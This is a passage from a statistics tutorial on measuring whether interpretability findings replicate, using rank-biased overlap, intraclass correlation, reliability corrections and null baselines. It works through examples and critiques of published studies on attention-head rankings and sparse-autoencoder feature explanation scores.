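The persistence *p* lies between 0 and 1. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) describes it as a searcher's patience. A reader looks at the first item in both lists, then continues to each next item with probability *p*. The chance of stopping at depth *d* is (1 − *p*)*p*^(*d*−1), which is the weight in the formula. RBO is therefore the average agreement between the lists down to the depth where the reader stops. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common at any depth.

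In the case with 14 important heads, where Kendall's correlation averages 0.19, RBO averages 0.93 with *p* = 0.9.

### A worked example

Suppose one run ranks five heads in the order a, b, c, d, e and another gives b, a, c, f, d. With *p* = 0.9:

| Depth | Shared heads | Agreement | Weight | Agreement × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.1000 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
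| 3 | a, b, c | 1 | 0.0810 | 0.0810 |
| 4 | a, b, c | 0.75 | 0.0729 | 0.0547 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d | 0.80 | 0.0656 | 0.0525 |

The last column adds up to 0.278. This is low because the five weights add up to only 0.41, and the remaining 0.59 belongs to depths that the lists don't reach. The usual solution is to assume that agreement stays at its last known value. For lists of length *k*, the extrapolated form is

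$$\mathrm{RBO}_{\mathrm{ext}} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d + p^{\,k} A_k$$

Here the extra term is 0.59 × 0.80 = 0.472, so the extrapolated RBO is 0.75. The Jaccard index for the same two lists is 4/6, or 0.67. Reordering the heads within either list would not change the Jaccard index, but RBO would rise to 0.85 if the second run had put a before b.

Well over half of the 0.75 comes from the extrapolation, so it helps to know how far off this could be. In the worst case, the lists share no further heads. The four heads they already share still count at later depths, where agreement falls to 4/6, 4/7 and so on. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, give a closed form for this minimum, which for two lists of length *k* is

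$$\mathrm{RBO}_{\min} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d + \frac{1-p}{p}\,X_k\left[\ln\frac{1}{1-p} - \sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{p^{\,d}}{d}\right]$$

In the example, the top five heads alone give a lower bound of 0.49. The upper bound is 0.87, which is reached if the sixth head is f in the first list and e in the second, and the lists agree completely from then on. The software that Moffat and colleagues describe returns both bounds.

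Papers report different forms of rank-biased overlap. Researchers typically report the extrapolated form, according to Corsi and Urbano's *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024), which also defines versions for tied scores. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of AI search results, instead stops the sum at the end of the shorter list and counts all later agreement as zero. Under that rule, the example would score 0.28, and two identical lists of five would score only 0.41. The choice hardly matters for complete rankings of a few hundred heads, because almost no weight remains beyond the last head.

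### How persistence sets the effective depth

The reader stops at an average depth of 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* = 0.9. The first ten ranks also affect agreement at every later depth, so they carry more weight than the first ten terms of the sum. A component that ranks *r* in one list and *s* in the other starts to count at the larger of the two depths, *m*, and from then on adds 1/*d* to the agreement at each depth *d*. Its total contribution to RBO is

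$$w_m = (1-p)\sum_{d=m}^{\infty} \frac{p^{\,d-1}}{d}$$

With *p* = 0.9, a head that ranks first in both lists adds 0.26 to the score, one that ranks second in both adds 0.16, and one that ranks tenth in both adds 0.02. A head that ranks first in one list and fifth in the other adds only 0.07. The contributions for ranks one to ten total 0.86, which is why papers report that the top ten carry about 86% of the weight, although the first ten terms of the sum account for only 65% of the weight.

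| *p* | Average stopping depth | Weight on the first rank | Weight on the first ten ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16% | 67% |

Changing *p* can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a team wants to know which of two models has the more stable ranking. The two runs on model 1 give the lists in the worked example. The two runs on model 2 give the lists a, b, c, d, e and a, f, b, g, c. Both of these lists rank head a first, but they share only three of their five heads.

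| *p* | RBO for model 1 | RBO for model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Model 2 looks more stable with *p* at 0.7 or below, and model 1 with *p* at 0.8 or above. Both results are valid, because the overlap score mostly reflects agreement about the leading head when *p* is small and agreement about a longer list when *p* is large. But a team that tries several values before picking one can choose which model looks more stable, so it should fix *p* before looking at the rankings.

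The claim usually suggests a value for *p*. If a team plans to discuss about ten heads, 0.9 is a natural choice, and for about twenty it is 0.95. Clarke and colleagues chose *p* by finding values that ranked search systems in much the same order as a standard measure that looks only at the first *k* results. They arrived at 0.80 for *k* = 3, 0.85 for 5, 0.90 for 10 and 0.95 for 20. They used older test data rather than the data they later analysed, so the choice of *p* did not depend on their results.

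### What two unrelated rankings would score

Two complete rankings of one model's heads have an RBO above 0 even when they are unrelated, because they contain the same heads and so must overlap at some depth. *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings* (2020) describes 0 as meaning that two rankings are independent, but that description doesn't apply to these rankings.

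The average follows from the chance level for top-*k* sets. Two random sets of *d* components out of *n* share *d*²/*n* on average, so the expected agreement at depth *d* is *d*/*n*. RBO averages this over the reader's stopping depths, and the average stopping depth is 1/(1 − *p*). The expected RBO is therefore about

$$E[\mathrm{RBO}] \approx \frac{1}{n(1-p)}$$

This is slightly too high because it assumes the reader can continue past the last component. The exact result for the extrapolated form is (1 − *p*^*n*)/(*n*(1 − *p*)), and the correction matters only when *n* is small.

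| Components | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 144 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.14 |
| 208 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| 1,024 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The invented example from the first section, with heads A to H, has an RBO of 0.86 at *p* = 0.9. Random orders of eight heads would average 0.71, so this is weaker evidence of agreement than the same score would be in a model with 1,024 heads, where it would be very far above chance.

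The average also doesn't show how lopsided the distribution is. Two random rankings of 208 heads usually score close to zero, but on average one pair in 208 has the same head in first place, which alone adds 0.26 to the score. Researchers need the whole distribution to judge how unusual a result is, and they can estimate it by shuffling the rankings many times and calculating RBO for each shuffle.

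### Comparing heads as a prompt gains examples

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* used RBO to test whether a model relies on the same heads when a prompt contains more worked examples. Each example is a sequence of three arbitrary words in which the third repeats either the first or the second. The model is then given two new words and must supply the third. When the rule is to repeat the first word, Gemma 2-2B gets 17% of answers right after one example and 99% after ten.

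The study ranked the heads by the effect of patching each one, with a separate ranking for each of three stages. Abstraction heads turn words into variables ("first item", "second item"), induction heads work out which variable comes next, and retrieval heads look up the word it stands for. The study chose rank-biased overlap (RBO) because about 90% of the heads had scores near zero, and their order was mostly noise. It used *p* = 0.9 and compared the rankings for one, two, four and ten examples.

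| Model | Heads | Stage | 1 and 2 examples | 1 and 10 examples | 4 and 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 208 | Abstraction | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| | | Induction | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| | | Retrieval | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1,024 | Abstraction | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| | | Induction | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| | | Retrieval | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 1,152 | Abstraction | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
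| | | Induction | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| | | Retrieval | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Across all comparisons, RBO ranged from 0.28 (Qwen's abstraction heads with one versus four examples) to 0.94 (Gemma's retrieval heads with two versus four). The study concludes that extra examples mainly strengthen a circuit that is already present. This fits Gemma and Llama well, but the evidence for Qwen is weaker, particularly when one ranking comes from prompts with a single example.

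The caption to the study's RBO results gives the expected score for unrelated rankings as about 1 − *p*, or 0.1, which is wrong for all three models. The formula above gives 0.048 for Gemma, 0.010 for Llama and 0.009 for Qwen, and would give 0.1 only for a model with 100 heads. The error makes chance agreement look higher than it is, so it doesn't help the paper's claim. Even the lowest result, 0.28, is about 32 times the chance level rather than three. The main text also gives a "random baseline" of 0.12 next to its RBO values for Gemma, but this is the chance overlap between two top-five sets, not an RBO.

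The study also tested its results against 5,000 sets of independent rankings, and every RBO had a tail probability below 0.001. As with top-*k* overlap, this test is easy to pass. Bootstrap intervals, from resampling the pairs of prompts, are more informative. The RBO for induction heads between one and ten examples was 0.72 in Gemma (95% interval 0.65 to 0.75) and 0.45 in Qwen (0.40 to 0.51). Sampling error is therefore too small to explain the difference between the two models. It could still explain part of the gap between each value and 1, because noise in either ranking lowers RBO. The repeat ceiling, which here is the RBO between rankings from two fresh samples with the same number of examples, would show how much.

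Qwen's 0.45 also depends heavily on one head. L20H26 ranks first among the induction heads with both one and ten examples, which contributes 0.26, more than half of the total. The two top-five lists have no other head in common. Only four induction heads stayed in the top ten at all four example counts, so some heads must have entered. This contradicts the study's claim that Qwen's leading heads mostly changed places and that new heads did not enter.

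The scores come only from prompts that the model answered correctly, even for one-example prompts, which Gemma and Qwen often got wrong. High agreement therefore shows that similar heads matter when the model succeeds, but not what those heads do when it fails.

### Score sizes and thresholds

RBO uses only the order of the components. Houben (2025) points out in *Extending Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO) to Relevance Profiles* that, for search results, RBO ignores how relevant each result is. For attention heads, a trivial change and a major one can therefore lower RBO by the same amount. With ten examples, Gemma's top two abstraction heads scored 2.07 and 2.03, while its top two induction heads scored 9.02 and 3.66. If a second run reversed either pair, RBO would fall by 0.1. The first reversal could easily be sampling noise, but the second would mean that a different head now dominated the induction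 stage.

Close scores may also explain some of the low RBO values for Qwen. With one example, its third, fourth and fifth abstraction heads scored 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, so a small error could have changed their order. Conversely, RBO can stay high while the scores change a lot. Gemma's leading induction head ranked first with both one example and ten, but its score rose from 1.40 to 9.02. RBO compares only the rankings, so the scores themselves were needed to show that the signal had grown.

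RBO has no standard ranges for interpretation, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) notes, which used it to compare human and AI rankings of 13 pieces of text. A universal threshold for high RBO would make little sense, because the chance level depends on *p* and the number of items. With *p* = 0.9, random orders of 13 items have an average extrapolated RBO of 0.57. Some of the values for Qwen are lower than that, even though its 1,152 heads would average only 0.009 by chance. An RBO value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives *p*, the number of components ranked, the form of RBO and the repeat ceiling.

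## Measuring agreement in the scores with intraclass correlation

Unlike top-*k* overlap and rank-biased overlap, the intraclass correlation (ICC) uses the size of the scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from consistent differences between components rather than differences between runs. Psychologists and medical researchers use it to check whether different raters give the same people similar scores. Here the components correspond to the people and the runs to the raters.

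### Calculating the ICC from a table of scores

In this invented example, a team scores five heads in three runs.

| Head | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All three runs rank the heads in the same order, so top-*k* overlap and rank-biased overlap are perfect. But the scores in run 3 are 0.30 higher on average. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write each score as a sum:

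$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *r_i* the lasting difference between component *i* and the average component, *c_j* a shift that affects every component in run *j*, and *v_ij* the remaining noise. To estimate how much each term varies, a researcher first calculates three mean squares. With *n* components and *k* runs, they are

$$MS_C = \frac{k\sum_i(\bar{x}_{i\cdot}-\bar{x})^2}{n-1} \qquad MS_R = \frac{n\sum_j(\bar{x}_{\cdot j}-\bar{x})^2}{k-1} \qquad MS_E = \frac{\sum_{ij}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_{i\cdot}-\bar{x}_{\cdot j}+\bar{x})^2}{(n-1)(k-1)}$$

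The first uses the differences between the heads' means, the second the differences between the runs' means, and the third what is left over. In the example they are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.0075. The variances follow from them:

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{MS_C-MS_E}{k} = 0.0975 \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{MS_R-MS_E}{n} = 0.0285 \qquad \sigma_v^2 = MS_E = 0.0075$$

Lasting differences between heads therefore account for 73% of the variance, shifts between runs for 21% and noise for 6%.

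### Three forms of the ICC

Whether the 21% counts as disagreement depends on the claim, which is why there is more than one ICC. Shrout and Fleiss gave the forms their usual names in 1979. ICC(2,1) counts shifts between runs as disagreement, and ICC(3,1) ignores them:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2} = 0.73 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2} = 0.93$$

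McGraw and Wong (1996) call these ICC(A,1), for absolute agreement, and ICC(C,1), for consistency. The oldest form, ICC(1,1), doesn't separate shifts from noise. It uses *MS_W*, the average variance among the scores of a single component, which is 0.036 here:

$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_C-MS_W}{MS_C+(k-1)MS_W} = 0.71$$

ICC(1,1) suits a study in which each component has its own runs, for example because the team drew separate prompts for each head. Most replications score every component in the same runs. For these, ICC(2,1) measures how closely another run would reproduce the scores, and ICC(3,1) how closely it would reproduce the differences between components.

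Shrout and Fleiss also distinguished runs that are a sample of possible runs from runs that are the only ones of interest. Liljequist and colleagues show that this distinction does not change the calculation. They recommend computing all three forms. If the values are close, there is little sign of a shift. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), a shift is probably present and ICC(1,1) is misleading. The ratio *MS_R*/*MS_E* gives a formal test for a shift. In the example it is 20, with a tail probability of about 0.0008.

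Five heads are too few for a precise estimate. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, the 95% interval for ICC(3,1) in the example runs from 0.70 to 0.99.

If the second number in the name is greater than 1, the ICC describes the reliability of an average over that many runs. In the example, ICC(2,3) is 0.89 and ICC(3,3) is 0.98. Averaged forms can make poor agreement look excellent. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the completeness of information in six items. ICC(2,1) was 0.51, but ICC(3,*k*), the reliability of the average over all 265 raters, was 1.00. A reader who wants to know how reliable one new run would be needs the single-run value.

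Medical researchers often don't report which version of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* reviewed 29 studies of continuous scores. Eighteen used an ordinary correlation, which misses shifts in the scores, and did not calculate an ICC. None of those that calculated an ICC stated which version they used. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on the best formula for repeated tests. In their 2016 guideline, as summarized in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, Koo and Li ask researchers to report the model, whether the value is for one measurement or an average, whether it is for agreement or consistency, and the confidence interval.

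### When a change of scale counts as disagreement

Two labs' scores may differ by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. If the second lab's score for every head is exactly twice the first lab's, the ordinary correlation is 1, but ICC(3,1) is only 0.80, because doubling the scores also doubles the gaps between heads. If the factor is ten, ICC(3,1) falls to 0.20. ICC(2,1) also depends on the average score, and is 0.65 if the first lab's scores are those of run 1 and the second lab's are twice as high.

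A difference in scale between runs should count as disagreement if the claim includes the size of the effect, such as "removing this head lowers performance by 0.9 logits", or if a tool will apply a fixed threshold to the scores. It shouldn't count if one lab measured logits and the other probabilities, because those units aren't comparable. In that case, before computing the ICC, the labs can express each score as a share of the model's total effect on the task, or divide each run's scores by their standard deviation. After the second adjustment, ICC(3,1) equals the average ordinary correlation between runs. The team should choose the adjustment before seeing the results, since rescaling can hide a real difference in effect size.

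Researchers should also calculate the ICC from signed scores, because absolute values hide a change of sign here too.

### How many runs to average

Averaging over *K* runs divides the noise variance by *K* and leaves the lasting differences unchanged. If one run has reliability *ρ*₁, the average of *K* runs has reliability

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) used ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,8) to measure agreement between people rating how strongly properties such as colour apply to words. A single rating had a reliability of 0.40, and the average of eight had a reliability of 0.84, as the formula predicts.

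Solving for *K* gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability *ρ**:

$$K = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1(1-\rho^*)}$$

| Reliability of one run | Runs needed for 0.8 | Runs needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 |

The same formula converts a split-half result into an estimate for the full data. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one direction from the output of each attention head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They repeated this on two sets of 64 documents and correlated the heads' effects between the sets. The correlation was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. With *K* = 2, the formula gives reliabilities of about 0.89, 0.59 and 0.69 for scores from all 128 documents. Reaching 0.8 in Pythia-160M would take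 about 355 documents. These estimates are approximate because the formula is for scores, and the correlations are between ranks.

Averaging scores over runs reduces only the variation between runs. If every run uses the same prompts, chance differences between components due to the choice of prompts are counted as lasting ones, and adding runs makes them look more reliable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, also warns that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt and model does not generalize to other prompts or models.

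### The ceiling on agreement between two noisy measures

Noise makes each set of scores more variable but, if it is independent, doesn't make them vary together. It therefore pulls the correlation between two sets towards zero. If the true scores have a correlation *r** and the measurements have reliabilities *ρ_X* and *ρ_Y*, the expected correlation is about

$$r_{\mathrm{obs}} = r^*\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

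Suppose a team matches the heads of two models, and the scores have a reliability of 0.6 in one model and 0.8 in the other. Even if the true scores were identical, the measured scores would correlate at only about 0.69, so a result of 0.65 would be close to the most the team could expect. When both runs analyse the same model with the same amount of data, the two reliabilities are equal and the ceiling is *ρ*, which is the repeat ceiling expressed as a correlation.

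Researchers often divide the observed correlation by this ceiling to estimate *r**. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared how 14 language models arrange their internal directions for true and false statements about different subjects. The average agreement between models was 0.798 after this kind of correction. A corrected figure estimates what perfect measurement would show, so papers should report it with the uncorrected figure and the reliabilities.

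When a correlation is corrected for unreliable scores, the reliabilities must be for the same amount of data as the correlation. In Pythia-160M, Basavaraj and Kumar found a correlation of 0.149 between the effect of their intervention and a measure of each head's geometry, and divided it by a ceiling of 0.645 to get 0.231. But the correlation used averages over both halves of the data, while the ceiling used the reliability of one half. They acknowledge this and treat the corrected correlation only as a diagnostic. With the reliabilities for the full data, the ceiling is about 0.77 and the corrected correlation is 0.19.

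The correction fails when a reliability is close to zero, because it then divides by a very small and uncertain number. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two scores for how hard training images are to learn, separately for each of 100 classes of image. With reliabilities estimated from two training seeds, the correction gave a correlation above 1 or below −1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 500 items, this more than halved the average squared error. With 50 items and a reliability of 0.2, their method made no correction in 87% of cases, which is sensible when the data can't support one.

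The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors in their two scores when both came from the same training run. Correlated errors of this kind raise the observed correlation, so they took the two scores from different seeds. With those scores, the correction raised the correlation on all 50,000 images from 0.64 to 0.88.

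### Why the scores of selected components fall

A component can reach the top of a ranking because it matters, because noise raised its score, or both. Since the noise won't repeat, the scores of selected components tend to fall in the next run, even when nothing about the model has changed. Li and Ni define reliability as the share of the differences between items that would reappear with a new seed, and this gives the size of the fall. If a component scores *x* in a run with mean *μ* and reliability *ρ*, its expected score in a repeat is

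$$E[x'] = \mu + \rho\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose the 144 heads of a model have an average score of 0.05, the top ten average 0.50, and the reliability is 0.6. In a second run on the same model, those ten heads should average 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.32. If a team then gets 0.32 for the matching heads in another model, it might report that the effect is a third weaker there, even though a second run on the original model would show the same drop.

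The formula is exact for normally distributed scores with equal noise. When a head scores far above all the others, luck probably accounts for less of its score, and the formula then shrinks that score too much. A safer method is to select the components on one set of prompts and report their scores from another. Selection also makes Saha Roy's measure slightly understate how much importance the first half's top heads retain in the second half. The measure divides by the total for the second half's own top heads, and choosing those heads for their high scores inflates that total.

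### Splitting the variance by source

A single ICC doesn't show whether a ranking changes because of the prompts, the scoring method or something else. Generalizability theory extends the ICC to several sources of variance at once. A generalizability study estimates how much variance each source contributes, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which measures how consistently chatbots recommend brands, uses the theory to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

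Suppose a team scores each component with *n_T* prompt templates and *n_M* scoring methods. The reliability of the differences between components is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_{CT}^2/n_T+\sigma_{CM}^2/n_M+\sigma_E^2/(n_T n_M)}$$

The term *σ²_CT* measures how much the differences between components change from template to template, and *σ²_CM* measures how much they change from method to method. If the four variances are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, one template and one method give a *G* of 0.50. Using ten templates with one method raises it to 0.78, but using ten methods with one template raises it only to 0.61. This version of *G* ignores shifts that affect all components equally, as ICC(3,1) does. For a claim about absolute scores, those shifts must also be counted as error.

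The estimates are imprecise when there are few items to compare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this analysis to the results of five language models on four safety benchmarks, each with four kinds of surrounding software. *G* was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to show much about whether the models' positions would replicate. Interpretability researchers usually have hundreds of components, but often only two or three methods or training seeds, so they can estimate the variance between components much better than the variance between methods or seeds.

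### Automatic scores for feature explanations

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) applied the ICC to scores for features of sparse autoencoders. The scores rate explanations of the features, not the features' importance. One language model writes a short explanation of a feature based on texts in which the feature is active, and a second model tests the explanation. Researchers use the scores to compare autoencoders and to choose features to study.

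The study used four scores:

- **Simulation** is the correlation between a feature's real activity on each token and the activity that a language model predicts from the explanation.
- **Detection** measures how well the model can use the explanation to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.
- **Fuzzing** measures how well it can tell whether marked tokens within a text are the ones that activate the feature.
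- **Purity** measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly express the concept in the explanation.

For detection and fuzzing scores, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study analysed features from one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and most experiments used between 159 and 267 features. In each experiment, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure: the corpus (four collections of text), the example texts (five random draws of ten from each feature's hundred strongest), the model that wrote the explanations (two models), or the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases). The table gives the ICC for each change, using ICC(1,1) for the draws and ICC(2,1) for the others.

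| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explaining model | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
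| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Most scores changed little when an explanation was reworded, but they changed a lot with a new corpus or a new sample of examples. Fuzzing was unreliable even for paraphrases. The paraphrase results may be somewhat too high, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity in Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, although the ICC for detection rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.87.

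A low intraclass correlation across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to one kind of text may get a high explanation score on Wikipedia and a low one on computer code, and both scores could be right.

The average score can stay stable while the ranking of features changes. In Apertus, the average detection score over all features stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 in the five draws, but the top ten features from one draw overlapped with those from another no more than random sets would (a lift of 0.99). For paraphrases, the lift was 43.8, meaning that about nine of the top ten stayed the same. Ties may cause some of the instability, because the detection scores in the paper's examples take only a few values, such as 0.60 and 0.65.

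The study also splits the variance by source. Corpus, draw, explaining model and wording together account for at least 85%, and the design of the autoencoder accounts for 0–15%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect the procedure rather than the autoencoders. The ICC results support this warning more strongly than the split does, because the split compares four sources combined with only one and leaves out the lasting differences between features. Individual features also can't be matched between designs, so the split only captures differences in the overall distribution of scores.

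### What a negative ICC means

Van der Ben and colleagues wrongly take the negative ICC for simulation to show that draws rank features "less consistent than chance". The true ICC is a share of variance and can't be negative, but the estimate falls below zero whenever *MS_C* is smaller than *MS_W*. If the true value is zero, this happens in about half of studies. Liljequist and colleagues call a negative value simply a bad estimate, which is most likely with few items. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) follows the usual practice in generalizability theory of setting negative variance estimates to zero.

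The 95% intervals for simulation and purity in Apertus lie entirely below zero, so chance does not fully explain these results. A more likely cause is a shift in scores between draws. In Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws, whereas random choices made separately for 239 features should move the average by only about 0.02. The averages in Apertus followed almost the same pattern, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something about each draw therefore seems to have affected all the features in both models. It may have been the texts used for testing, which van der Ben and colleagues suspect caused the instability. One feature got nearly identical explanations in all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

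Shifts of this kind make ICC(1,1) invalid. Liljequist and colleagues show that it then estimates

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2-\sigma_c^2/k}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2-\sigma_c^2/k}$$

This is negative if the variance between draws is more than *k* times the variance between features. The published means and standard deviations allow a rough calculation of ICC(3,1), which ignores the shifts. For simulation, it is about 0.12 in Pythia and 0.04 in Apertus. For purity, it is about 0.12 in Pythia and 0.01 in Apertus. The scores are still very unreliable, but there is no sign that the draws disagree more than unrelated rankings would.

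### Why the ICC depends on which components are included

The main weakness of the ICC is that it compares the noise with the spread of the components in the study. Without shifts between runs, it can be written as

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma_v/\sigma_r)^2}$$

The same amount of noise therefore gives a higher ICC when the components' scores differ more. For the eight heads A to H in the first section's example, ICC(3,1) between the two runs is 0.89. It is 0.65 for the top four heads alone and 0.67 for the bottom four, so much of the agreement over all eight comes from the gap between the two groups. A single head that scores far above the rest can raise the ICC in the same way.

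In Van der Ben and colleagues' results, the ICC for detection in Apertus was 0.07 across draws and 0.93 across paraphrases. The published standard deviations imply that the noise in a single score was similar in the two experiments, at about 0.047 and 0.043. The lasting differences between features, however, had a standard deviation of about 0.01 in the first and 0.15 in the second. The experiments used different numbers of features (159 and 256), and the second also kept the test texts fixed, so any luck in those texts counted as a lasting difference. Comparing ICCs between studies, tasks or models therefore requires separate figures for the noise and the lasting differences. It also requires the same rule for including components, because a team that drops all heads with scores near zero will usually get a lower ICC than one that keeps them.

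### Skewed scores and transformations

Confidence intervals for the ICC usually assume that the lasting differences and the noise are normally distributed, and that the noise is equally large for every component. Importance scores often violate both assumptions. A few heads have large scores while most are close to zero, and high-scoring components may be noisier, as Méloux and colleagues' results for edges suggest. In Li and Ni's simulations, upper bounds designed to hold 90% of the time held only 79–84% when noise increased strongly with the score.

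Taking logarithms helps if noise grows in proportion to the score. It also turns a constant factor between labs into a constant shift, which doesn't affect ICC(3,1). But zero and negative scores have no real logarithm, and small changes near zero are magnified. In the example with heads A to H, head F falls from 0.07 to 0.04 and head A from 0.90 to 0.55, yet the fall in F is larger on a log scale. Adding a constant before taking logs reduces this problem, as *The Dice Roll Method* does by adding 0.5 to its counts. For importance scores, a constant about as large as the noise is reasonable. The inverse hyperbolic sine also works for negative scores. It behaves like a logarithm for large values and leaves small ones almost unchanged, so the scores need dividing by the noise level first.

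Replacing each run's scores with ranks removes the influence of extreme values and any difference in scale. If there are no ties, ICC(3,1) then equals the average Spearman correlation between runs. But as with ordinary rank correlations, the many heads near zero count as much as the few that matter. For heads A to H, ICC(3,1) is 0.89 with the raw scores, 0.95 with logs and 0.93 with ranks, so the choice makes little difference. In a model with hundreds of heads near zero, the choice could determine whether the scores appear to replicate, because ICC(3,1) mostly reflects agreement about the few largest heads if it uses raw scores, and about the rest if it uses ranks.

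## Building a null baseline that matches the claim

The simplest null baseline makes every component equally likely to reach the top of a ranking, which makes it easy to beat. Stricter nulls keep some features of the real runs and randomize the rest, so beating each one rules out a different explanation for the agreement.

| Null | What it keeps from the real runs | What agreement above it shows |
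|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sets | The number of components selected | The two selections are related in some way |
| Matched random sets | Also the number from each layer and of each type | The runs agree on particular components, not just on layers or types |
| Score-weighted random sets | Also how likely each component is to score highly | The runs agree more than the weights alone would predict |
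| Permuted labels | Every score, but not which component it belongs to | The same as uniform or matched sets, but for any statistic |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the prompts and the analysis code | The agreement depends on what the model learned |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability claims need explicit statistical tests, gives a formula for the tail probability that works with all of these. To apply it to a replication:

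1. Calculate the agreement between the real runs, *T*_obs, with any statistic.
2. Generate a pair of runs by the chosen kind of chance, and put them through every later step of the real analysis, including any matching of components between models.
3. Repeat step 2 *B* times and record each agreement, *T_b*.
4. Calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

The added ones keep the tail probability above zero. The test is valid for any *B*, but the smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100.

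### Matching on layer and component type

Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Two top-ten lists drawn at random share 10²/1,024 = 0.10 heads on average. If the behaviour depends on only four layers and both lists must come from them, there are 128 candidates, and the expected overlap rises to 10²/128 = 0.78, eight times as high.

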